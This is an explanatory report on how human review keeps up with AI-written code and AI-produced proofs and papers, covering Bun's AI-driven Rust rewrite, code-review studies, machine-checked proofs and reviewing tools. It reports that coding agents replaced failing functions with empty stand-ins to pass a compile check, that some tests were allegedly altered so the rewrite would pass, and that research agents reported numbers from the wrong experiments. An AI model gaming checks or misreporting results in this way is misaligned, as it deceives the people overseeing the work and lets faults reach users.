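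### What Sumner relied on instead of reading

Bun's original language, Zig, leaves programmers to free memory by hand, and Bun had many bugs in which code used memory after freeing it or never freed it. The compiler for Rust, the new language, rejects the first kind of mistake in ordinary code and prevents many cases of the second. The AI model was a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner works for the company that sells the model.

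Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing tests. The developers had written them in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so the same tests could run against both versions. On one Linux system, the suite contained 60,624 tests that made about 1.39 million comparisons between actual and expected results. Sumner merged the new code only after every test passed on all six platforms, and he confirmed by hand that the tests were running and not being skipped.

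At least two other AI agents also reviewed the code that each agent wrote. The reviewers did not see the writer's reasoning and were told to assume that the code was wrong. They caught errors that the compiler had accepted, including one that would have freed the same memory twice.

The agents sometimes satisfied a check without doing the work. When Sumner asked them to make every part of the program compile, they replaced functions that failed to compile with empty stand-ins. He noticed this because he was monitoring the output, and he changed the instructions. He also told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it.

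Sumner writes that he read "a lot of the code" himself, comparing the Zig and Rust versions side by side, but he gives no number of lines. He also checked whether the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies between the two.

A translated program is unusually easy to check, because the old version gives the right answer for any input it handled correctly. Someone who asks an AI system for a new feature has no old version to compare it with and may have no tests either.

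### What people have reported about Bun since

By July 8, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced, and the team had fixed them all. He describes two that show how tests and readers can fail in different ways.

In the first case, a line of code looked almost the same in Zig and Rust but behaved differently. Zig's "assert" always runs the code inside it, while the Rust version the agents used runs it only in test builds. That code updated a list that lets a web page refresh while a developer edits it, so refreshing stopped working in the released program for some projects. A person comparing the two versions could easily have missed the difference.

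In the second case, an agent set a limit to 64 instead of 2,048 and left a comment that this was a placeholder. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which real projects exceeded. No test failed, but a reader would probably have noticed the comment.

The count of 19 is a minimum because it includes only faults found before the first stable release. According to Bun (2026), that release, on August 20, fixed more than 2,900 issues. A later release, announced on October 10 in *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026), fixed another 166. These totals don't separate faults caused by the rewrite from older ones, so we can't calculate a miss rate from them.

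Outside reports are mixed. The database company Prisma ran the same script on both versions. With the old one, memory use passed 900 MiB after about 96 repetitions and kept growing in a longer run. With the new one, it peaked at about 118 MiB over 4,096 repetitions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has used the new version since June. The programmer Simon Willison confirmed this by inspecting the installed program, and concluded that the new version was running on millions of devices (Willison 2026).

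Tero Piirainen, a user, makes the most detailed criticism in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*. Sumner had announced the stable release for July 7, and it was more than six weeks late. Piirainen counted more than 5,000 open pull requests, and spending ten minutes on each would take about 833 hours. He also found that a bot had made 15,800 commits (saved changes) in a month, compared with Sumner's 790. The delays alone don't show that the new code is bad, since a careful team might also postpone a release to fix what early users found.

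Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports a more serious complaint, that the project altered some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner writes that no test was skipped or deleted. Both claims could be true, because changing what a test expects is neither skipping nor deleting it. Settling the matter would require reading the changes to the tests, which is much less work than reading the program.

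### A company that doubled its output

Bun is a single project, and its developers reported most of the results themselves. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a whole company, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. None of the researchers worked at the company, whose only role was to share its data. The company sells customer-support software and has several hundred engineers, who could use AI tools without spending limits. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

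Developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, the tenth month after the announcement. Some of this growth might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues used staggered difference-in-differences. This method compares each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then adjusts for the change among colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. If a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26, a rise of 30%, while those colleagues' output rises by 10%, the estimated effect of AI is 1.3/1.1, or a rise of about 18%. "Staggered" means that developers started at different times, which helps to separate the effect of AI from that of a particular month.

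The main version of the analysis is a regression,

$$\log y_{it} = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta_1\,\text{Adopted}_{it} + \beta\,\log(1+\text{use}_{i,t-1}) + \varepsilon_{it},$$

where $y_{it}$ is developer i's number of pull requests in month t, $\alpha_i$ absorbs lasting differences between developers, and $\delta_t$ absorbs whatever affected everyone in that month. "Use" is the number of AI-written lines that the developer had accumulated by the previous month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use, reaching 1.46 times its earlier level at the usage of April 2026. He and colleagues give this as their main estimate, well below the raw doubling.

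The researchers caution that pull requests are only a proxy for productivity, since a count doesn't measure how much the code accomplishes. They also caution that the size of the effect is uncertain because developers weren't randomly assigned to use AI. The method assumes that, without AI, adopters would have followed the same trend as their colleagues. Output was flat in the months before adoption, which supports this assumption, but a developer might have started working differently in the same month for other reasons. When the researchers compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, the estimated average effect fell to between 14% and 18%, and neither estimate was statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

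The two caveats matter less for the changes in review, which He and colleagues counted directly. The table shows these changes. Its last row is calculated from the number of lines each developer changed in a month, at 200 lines an hour.

| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests in the whole company (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| People who review (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
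| Pull requests per reviewer (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 2.0 |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |
| Time to read one developer's monthly changes carefully | 26 hours | 63 hours |

Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did. People's total review work still increased, because the company handled 3.1 times as many pull requests. The number that received a written comment from a person rose by about two thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. About half of all pull requests were approved without comment, both before and after. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approvals without comment per reviewer roughly doubled.

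If developers shared the work equally, reading every change carefully would now take each of them about 39% of a 160-hour working month, compared with 16% before. The average pull request in April 2026 changed about 288 lines, which take 86 minutes to read carefully. At $100 an hour, that reading costs about $144. This is much more than the roughly $19 per pull request that the company spent on Claude Code, its main AI tool, although the $19 leaves out the developer's own time.

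Among pull requests that a person commented on, the slowest tenth took more than 73 hours to finish in 2026, down from 114 at the peak but still above the 63 or so before the growth. The company's overall waiting times recovered mainly because more changes bypassed human review.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise. In the week after merging AI-written code, developers were more likely to submit a bug fix, but their likelihood of submitting a new feature rose by nearly the same amount, so they seem to have been doing more work in general rather than repairs in particular. The researchers warn that these measures miss undiscovered defects, outages and code that has become hard to maintain.

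### More code, fewer extra releases

A company can merge twice as many changes without giving its customers twice as much software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, comparing those who began using an AI tool with similar developers, before and after adoption. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the cumulative rise to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

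The effect shrank at each later stage. MIT Sloan reports that the same developers had 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Across four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps and no increase in total use.

They attribute this to human bottlenecks and estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. An elasticity that low means that more of one input can hardly make up for too little of the other. To see the effect, let A be the AI contribution and H the human one, give them equal weight, and set both to 1 at the start. A standard formula for output with an elasticity of 0.25 is

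$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

If A rises by 180%, to 2.8, output rises by only 24%. Even if A grows without limit, output rises by at most 26%. The equal weights are an assumption for illustration, but the calculation shows how releases could rise by only 30% when coding activity nearly triples.

These figures don't show how much of the gap is due to slow checking, because reviewing is only one of the human steps between a commit and a release. People also decide what to build, combine changes from several authors and support the result. AI tools may also lead people to split the same work into more commits, which would explain part of the gap.

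### What people do when reading falls behind

The company that He and colleagues studied responded by handing review to machines, and late in the study it also began approving some changes automatically. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) is the largest test of how this affects review. It covers 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in 207 open-source projects that had moved from human review to review assisted by language models, and then to review by AI agents that can carry out several steps on their own. The study coded each discussion as a sequence of human and AI contributions, and found that reviews begun by an agent, or involving several agents, were associated with faster decisions. The faster decisions did not come with better reviews. The study does not report the same gain in speed for projects that had adopted language-model reviewers quickly.

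These are associations, and maintainers might choose agents for the changes that are easiest to decide. The study also includes only pull requests that a person or a program reviewed, so it can't show what happens when a project stops reviewing.

Some teams have a policy of merging code unread. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." More often, people skip reviews because they are tired. Developers told the researchers that AI had increased the number and size of pull requests and that some submitters took little care over their code. They described fatigue and reviews that became shallow or never happened.

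Estimates of how often code changes go unreviewed depend on how researchers count. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written for popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review, and only 16% had a recorded review involving a person. The paper warns that a maintainer may read a change without leaving a record. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) calculated each project's share of merged changes without review, and the median across projects was near zero in every month. Both results can be right if a few very large projects accept many unreviewed changes, because those projects dominate a pooled count but hardly affect a median.

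*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* also found evidence that projects rank changes by risk. Among projects that merge some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 41% of their changes that reorganise code and 25% of their bug fixes. The unreviewed share of changes written by people varied less, from 8% to 14% across all types.

The less people read a program, the more they depend on its tests, so leaving the tests unread is risky even though a mistake in a test doesn't reach users directly. An agent that weakens a test can make a faulty program pass, and in these projects people are least likely to check that kind of change.

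Sumner read a sample of Bun's code, partly to check the AI reviewers. A small sample is more useful for that than for finding bugs. Suppose he had picked 100 of the 1,448 translated files at random and found no discrepancy that the reviewers had missed. He could be 95% confident that they had missed discrepancies in fewer than about 3% of the files, or about 43 files. This calculation assumes that he would recognise every discrepancy, and the "assert" fault shows how hard that can be.

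Maintainers can also reduce the number of submissions they receive. Scientific American reports that some open-source projects are getting more low-quality, AI-driven submissions, which take up their core developers' time. In January 2026, Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, announced that the project's rewards for reporting security flaws would stop at the end of the month. About 15% of reports had once described real flaws, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did, so maintainers had to read more than 20 reports on average to find one real flaw, up from about seven.

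Ending the rewards removes a reason to submit unchecked reports and takes none of the maintainers' time. It may also discourage skilled researchers who would have found real flaws for the money. A confirmation rate reflects how many bad reports people had to read, but not how many good reports a new rule has discouraged.

### Why surveys of checking time are weak evidence

In January 2026 Sonar, which sells software for checking code, published a survey of more than 1,100 developers. Only 48% said they always check AI-assisted code before committing it, and 38% said reviewing it took more effort than reviewing a colleague's code. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, reported in 2025 that teams using AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests and took 91% longer to review them. Both companies benefit if customers believe that code review is a problem.

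Self-reported checking times are also imprecise, because few developers record when they start and stop reading, and they often read while editing or running the code. "Checking" can mean anything from glancing at the changes to testing them for an hour. People may also be reluctant to admit that they approved something unread. In the METR trials, developers misjudged even whether AI had made them faster, which is easier to judge than how many minutes they spent checking.

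Telemetry avoids errors of memory but often measures elapsed time rather than reading time. If a pull request waits two days before a reviewer spends ten minutes on it, a system that records opening and merging times will count two days. Faros AI's 91% may therefore reflect longer waits more than longer reading. The study by He and colleagues has the same limitation because it doesn't measure how long people spent reading.

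### Can tests, types and staged release replace reading?

Many developers would reply that a team doesn't need to read every line if it has good tests, a strict compiler and a way to release changes gradually. Reading is also unreliable. In the experiments with planted bugs, only about half of the reviewers found each one, so reading all of Bun once would have left many faults in place.

The compiler's part of this argument has the clearest support. Rust checks how ordinary code uses memory and requires programmers to mark the parts it cannot check with the word "unsafe". In July, about 27,000 of Bun's roughly 780,000 lines were in blocks marked this way. At 200 lines an hour, a person could read those blocks for memory faults in 135 hours, compared with 3,900 for the whole program. They might also need to read some of the surrounding code, but the marks show where to start. The marks don't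 help find faults like the wrong filename limit, which is valid Rust.

Staged release gives evidence about failures that tests missed. If a new version runs n times and never fails, the chance of failure per run is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 100,000 clean runs, that chance is below about 0.003%. Bun's team offered an early version for months before the stable release, and Claude Code's users ran it from June. The team probably found many of the 19 faults this way.

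This calculation assumes that later runs resemble the earlier ones and that somebody notices a failure. Neither holds for a security hole, which may cause no trouble until an attacker looks for it. Sumner's team checked for security holes with 11 rounds of AI review and a program that feeds unusual inputs to Bun's parsers, the parts that interpret source text. After 100 billion runs, the program had led to about 15 pull requests. It doesn't test code outside the parsers, such as the code that decides who may read a file.

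Whether reading tested code is worth the time depends mostly on the share of faults that the tests catch, which teams seldom report. Suppose that one pull request in ten contains a fault and that a careful reader finds half of the faults that remain after testing. If tests catch 95% of faults, 100 pull requests still contain half a fault on average. Reading them all at the 86 minutes each calculated above takes about 144 hours, so the reader finds one fault for every 580 hours of work. If tests catch only half of the faults, the reader finds one for every 58 hours.

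Teams could measure it with mutation testing, in which a program makes small changes to the code, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and counts how many cause at least one test to fail. Neither Sumner nor He and colleagues report this count. The rate of undone changes stayed flat in the company study, which is consistent with good tests, but also with human review that had never caught much or faults that take years to appear.

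Relying on tests also requires people to know what the tests check. At a minute each, reading Bun's 60,624 tests would take about 1,010 hours, not much less than the faster estimate for reading the program. Sumner could skip this because developers had written the tests over several years, each to record something they wanted Bun to do. When an AI agent writes a new program and its tests together, both may contain the same misunderstanding, and a person has to read the code or the tests to find it.

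## Mathematics and science when results arrive faster than referees

Bun's developers could rely on 60,624 tests. Mathematicians and scientists rarely have anything like that, so journals and conferences ask a few expert referees to read each paper before publication. Refereeing was already failing for some very long proofs decades before AI systems wrote any.

### Proofs that exhausted their referees

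Thomas Hales sent his proof of the Kepler conjecture, about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data, to the *Annals of Mathematics* in 1998. The journal's 12 referees, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported in 2003 that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all of the computer calculations. The editor, Robert MacPherson, wrote to Hales that they never would, "because they have run out of energy to devote to the problem".

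The 99% was the referees' level of confidence, not a measured miss rate, because nobody knew how many errors such a panel overlooks. Hales and his colleagues later published a list of corrections, none of which overturned the theorem, and the 2014 formal proof removed the remaining doubt.

The weak point in the classification of finite simple groups was a part of the proof that nobody had finished. Groups describe symmetry, and simple groups cannot be broken down into smaller groups, much as prime numbers cannot be factored. The classification theorem lists all the finite ones. Its proof fills more than 10,000 pages in several hundred articles by about 100 authors. At an hour a page, one reader would need about five years of full-time work.

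Daniel Gorenstein, who coordinated much of the work on the classification of finite simple groups, announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete. But the part on quasithin groups relied on a manuscript of about 800 pages that its author never finished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a proof of about 1,200 pages, after mathematicians had been citing the theorem as proved for about 20 years. Even referees who caught every error in the published articles would have missed this gap, because each was responsible for a single article and the problem was that an article was missing.

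### Can a proof that nobody has read be a proof?

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. A computer checked well over a thousand cases in about 1,200 hours. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979, in "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance", that accepting this proof meant changing what mathematicians count as a proof. Until then, he wrote, a mathematician had to be able to survey a proof, meaning read and check it from beginning to end. Nobody could survey the computer's part, so people believed it because they trusted a machine, which made their evidence more like an experimental result.

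Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who trust a genius called Simon so completely that "Simon says" becomes an accepted step in their proofs. He thought an appeal to a computer had the same form.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people check that they have a proof, not part of what makes something a proof. On his view, Appel and Haken had changed the method of checking but not the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker added that anyone who relies on a long hand calculation is already trusting a fallible calculator.

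Teller's reply is stronger on correctness, particularly for formal proofs, because anyone can inspect a proof assistant's kernel, while the Martians can't look inside Simon. Tymoczko's worry is stronger on understanding, since nobody can learn why a theorem is true from a proof that nobody has surveyed. When Alpöge released his 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, mathematicians still disagreed about what a proof is worth if a computer has checked it but no person has read it in full (Hindustan Times, *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, 2026).

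### The Navier-Stokes claim

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move. There is a $1 million Millennium Prize for settling whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a fluid at rest that, when pushed by a smooth force, forms a shrinking vortex whose speed grows without bound while its total energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write a formal version and check it in Lean.

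According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, but they still had to confirm that the formal statement matched the problem. For example, the prize problem requires smooth forces. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose method inspired the AI work, had already built solutions that break down, but with forces that were not smooth. A formal statement that left out the word "smooth" would have been much easier to prove.

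Checking that the formal proof matched the accompanying paper took longer. On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported that the two did not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably solves the problem by a different argument from the one in the paper, and OpenAI said that its models might have found two different proofs (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, 2026). The kernel has therefore checked an argument that few people can read, while mathematicians who want to understand the result have been studying a paper that the kernel never checked.

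Competition also shifted work from authors to readers. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had a Lean-verified proof about a related problem, the Euler equations, by 22 August and meant to write it up properly. They released their three papers early after word of their progress reached OpenAI. Quanta Magazine reports that Buckmaster apologised for one of them, which he said "can only be described as AI slop".

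### 722 manuscripts in one day

OpenAI followed with a much larger release on 6 October. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, in 722 manuscripts grouped into 372 families of related results. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If a specialist needed a 40-hour week to check each manuscript, checking them all would take about 28,900 hours, or more than 14 person-years. Only a handful of people may be competent to check any one of them.

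Lean could take over part of this work. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a formal proof. If each family has one main result, about 216 main results had no formal proof. OpenAI said that proofs without a formal version might contain errors, and it promised to fix any errors quickly and keep the earlier versions public.

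The first corrections came within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 others, according to a count by Retraction Watch, a website that tracks withdrawn research, cited in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Those 17 are 2.4% of the manuscripts. This is a lower limit on the share with faults, since faults in manuscripts that nobody has read have not been found.

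Channel 24's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) summarises an article in which Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read one of the manuscripts, about a problem he had long found interesting. He found it so unclear that, as a referee, he would have rejected it immediately. Lee also asked an AI system, GPT-5.6 Sol, about one of the most prominent results, and it called the claim a serious hallucination. She had no correct answer to compare this with, so the system may have found a fault or raised a false alarm.

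Reports differ on whether outside mathematicians had confirmed the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release had confirmed them. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that this group had not endorsed them. The second account is more plausible, because the group's main task was to advise on how to publish, and the corrections began the next day.

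The table shows how far checking had got on this release and other prominent claims by late November.

| Claim | Checking so far |
|---|---|
| Navier-Stokes (OpenAI, September) | Lean accepted a formal proof; Hansen's team found that it differs from the paper |
| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI, October) | Formal proofs for about 42% of main results; 3 manuscripts withdrawn and 14 revised by 7 October |
| Existence of Yang-Mills theory (OpenAI, October) | OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists consider it |
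| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge, November) | Several independent mathematicians and the Mathlib Initiative confirmed the formal proof |
| A later Navier-Stokes claim (November) | Nobody outside the team had checked it |

Even a confirmed proof does not earn the prize at once, because the rules require publication in a refereed journal followed by two years of scrutiny (Port, *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*). OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize for Navier-Stokes.

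### Reviewing at a machine-learning conference

Most scientific papers have no formal proof, and reviewers are the main check on them. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, received 15,671 submissions to its main track in 2024 and 21,575 in 2025, an increase of 38%. It had 20,518 reviewers in 2025.

Conferences seldom publish how long a review takes. In a 2018 survey across many fields by Publons, a company that recorded peer reviews, researchers reported a median of five hours. ICLR, a conference similar to NeurIPS, collected about 75,800 reviews of 19,490 submissions for its 2026 meeting, or 3.9 per paper. At that rate and five hours per review, NeurIPS 2025 would have needed about 420,000 hours of reviewing, or 20 hours from each reviewer. Reviewers are unpaid and usually have a few weeks to do this work.

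Some referees appear to have handed their reviewing to AI systems. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) cites a report in *Nature* that AI systems had generated 21% of the reviews at ICLR, a major AI conference. The figure came from Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text. If it is right, people may have done very little reading for about 16,000 reviews, although a reviewer could also read a paper carefully and let an AI system write the report.

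Independent panels often disagree about the same paper. In 2021 the NeurIPS organisers sent 882 submissions to two committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. Two committees that each accepted 23% of papers at random would disagree on about 35%, so the real committees did somewhat better than chance. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. A single acceptance is therefore weak evidence about a borderline paper. The experiment doesn't show how often either committee missed an error, because some of the disagreement reflects differing opinions about which sound work is interesting.

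### Discarding bad proofs before an expert reads them

A filter can save experts' time if it removes many faulty candidates and almost no sound ones. In the release of 722 manuscripts, for example, discarding the one correct proof of a famous conjecture would be far worse than an unnecessary week of reading. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) therefore fixes the false-alarm rate (the share of sound proofs discarded) at a low level, such as 5%, and then tries to minimize the miss rate (the share of faulty proofs let through). Experts read everything the filter lets through.

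Their system, OSVERIFY, separates finding an error from judging it, as Christiano and Leike had suggested for people:

1. A language model splits a written proof into two parts and splits each of those again.
2. It looks for errors in the whole proof and in every part, always with the full text in view.
3. A second model call judges each suspected error 16 times, deciding whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof.
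4. OSVERIFY rejects the proof if the share of "serious" verdicts for any one error passes a threshold.

The threshold is set using sound proofs so that at most 5% of them exceed it. A minor slip therefore does not get a proof rejected, but one confirmed serious error is enough to reject it.

The saving depends on how rare sound candidates are. Let p be the share of candidates that are sound, f the false-alarm rate and m the miss rate. The number of candidates an expert reads for each sound one is

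$$1 + \frac{(1-p)\,m}{p\,(1-f)}.$$

Suppose one candidate in 100 is sound and f is 5%. Without a filter, an expert reads 100 candidates to find the sound one. The table shows how many the expert reads with each filter, calculated from the results of Nie and colleagues for one language model. "Voting" means asking the same model 16 times whether the whole proof is right.

| Test set | Voting | OSVERIFY | OSVERIFY after training the judge |
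|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (undergraduate competition) | 65 | 32 | 12 |
| Hard2Verify (olympiad-level) | 33 | 17 | 19 |
| FirstProof-Eval (research-level) | 68 | 45 | 40 |

On average, OSVERIFY let through 46% fewer faulty proofs than voting, and 57% fewer after Nie and colleagues trained the judging step on examples of real and imaginary errors. The gain was smallest on research-level proofs, where expert time is scarcest.

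These savings are in the number of proofs read. Hard2Verify's annotators needed about 90 minutes to grade a solution, so at that pace OSVERIFY would cut reading time from about 50 hours to 25 for each sound proof found. The actual time saved may be smaller, because the faulty proofs that survive a filter probably have subtler errors that take longer to find. Nie and colleagues also chose the thresholds on the same proofs they used to measure performance, which tends to inflate the results. Results for several settings varied widely when they resampled the model's verdicts.

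They then ran OSVERIFY with stronger models on real papers. It found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints they tried, each of which claimed to solve a central problem. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions survived correction. If the 11 had been a random sample of OpenAI's papers, they would imply with 95% confidence that more than three quarters of such papers contain a mistake like these. The sample was not random, but the result suggests that many more manuscripts needed correction or withdrawal than the 17 corrected or withdrawn on 7 October. OSVERIFY also found errors in published papers that their authors confirmed.

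Nie and colleagues report that OSVERIFY helped an AI system prove three open conjectures in the Langlands program, a branch of mathematics that connects number theory with geometry. Human experts confirmed the proofs. Shurui Liu, a coauthor of the paper, also wrote up the proofs, so checks by people outside the group would be more convincing.

### Numbers that belong to another experiment

Readers of experimental papers usually can't repeat the work and have to trust the numbers. *Into the Unknown*, a test of AI research agents, gave nine agents 15 open problems each, and an AI judge found that only 21 of their 135 papers met its standards of integrity. To find out what had gone wrong, *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) traced 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand through the files the agents had left behind.

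About four in five of the unsupported numbers did appear in those files, but they came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. For example, an agent might train a model several times and report one run's accuracy as another's. The obvious automatic check, searching the agent's files for the reported value, therefore accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around a number with the labels on each result in the files. It certifies a number only if the right source fits clearly better than nearby decoys. Human annotators agreed that 78 of the 85 claims it certified (92%) came from the right source. On papers held back from development, they agreed on 27 of 29.

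The program certified only about 23% of the claims it evaluated, so people still have to trace most numbers themselves. They can't treat the uncertified claims as false, because annotators found that 57% of them in one sample and 72% in another had the right source. At those rates, if the program certified 23 of a paper's 100 numbers, rejecting the other 77 would discard between 44 and 55 correctly sourced ones. A language model given the same evidence accepted more of the correctly sourced numbers, but also about three times as many misattributed ones.

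OSVERIFY saves reviewers time by discarding proofs it rates as very likely wrong, while this program saves time by clearing numbers it rates as very likely right. A person still has to check the rest. Reviewers also still need to judge the work as a whole, because a correctly traced number can come from a badly designed experiment.

### Should authors pay for checking?

A tool like Alfaqeeh's works only if authors publish their files, and OpenAI's 17 hours of formalisation saved every later reader from checking the steps of the formal proof. In both cases, some extra work done once by the author reduces the work for each checker. Nie and colleagues note the mathematician Henry Cohn's warning in September that releasing unverified AI-written solutions shifts a great deal of work onto the research community.

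Ma proposes to shift some of the work of checking back to authors. He argues that the effort of writing a plausible paper used to discourage careless submissions, and that AI has removed this filter without making papers much easier to check. Prose makes checking harder, because each reviewer has to work out which evidence supports which claim and which assumptions the authors left unstated. Ma wants authors to publish a "blueprint" alongside the paper, a diagram that connects claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions with links such as "supports" and "contradicts". A reviewer could examine one claim and its support without reconstructing the whole argument, and could attach objections to specific claims.

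Ma borrows the idea from a tool that mathematicians use to divide a long Lean proof into small lemmas, so that many people, including non-experts, can each work on one. Lean settles whether a lemma holds. He acknowledges that other sciences have no such test, so a person still has to judge whether evidence supports a claim.

Whether a blueprint saves time overall depends on how many people check the paper. Suppose it takes an author ten hours and saves each reader who checks the argument one hour. With four reviewers and no other careful readers, the community loses six hours. It saves time only if more than ten people check the paper closely, which probably happens for influential papers and not for most others. Ma argues that AI systems can do much of the work of building a blueprint. But this would reduce the work for people submitting careless papers as well as for honest authors, so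 blueprints would not restore the old filter, and their value would rest entirely on making papers faster to check.

Ma answers several objections. One is that reviewers spend much of their effort deciding whether a result is new and important, which a blueprint doesn't help with. He agrees, and claims only to make it easier to check whether the conclusions follow. Another is that better AI reviewers would solve the problem without any change to papers. He replies that careless authors can keep using weaker systems, and that reviewers must check papers one at a time, however easily others produce them. This reply is less convincing if AI reviewers become accurate and cheap to run, since they too could check every paper. OSVERIFY is an early step in that direction.

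The objection about gaming is harder to answer, because a generator that can write a plausible paper can also draw a plausible diagram, which may hide the weakest step inside one large box. Ma concedes this, and says only that explicit links make some contradictions easier to spot. A blueprint shows only what the author included, so a reviewer has to know that a control experiment should be there to notice that it is missing.

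Ma has built a prototype but has not yet tested whether blueprints save time. He suggests measuring how long authors take to make them, and comparing how quickly and accurately reviewers find errors with and without them. He also notes that the proposal could backfire if a conference required blueprints from every author but its reviewers still read the whole paper, since authors would spend more time without saving reviewers any.
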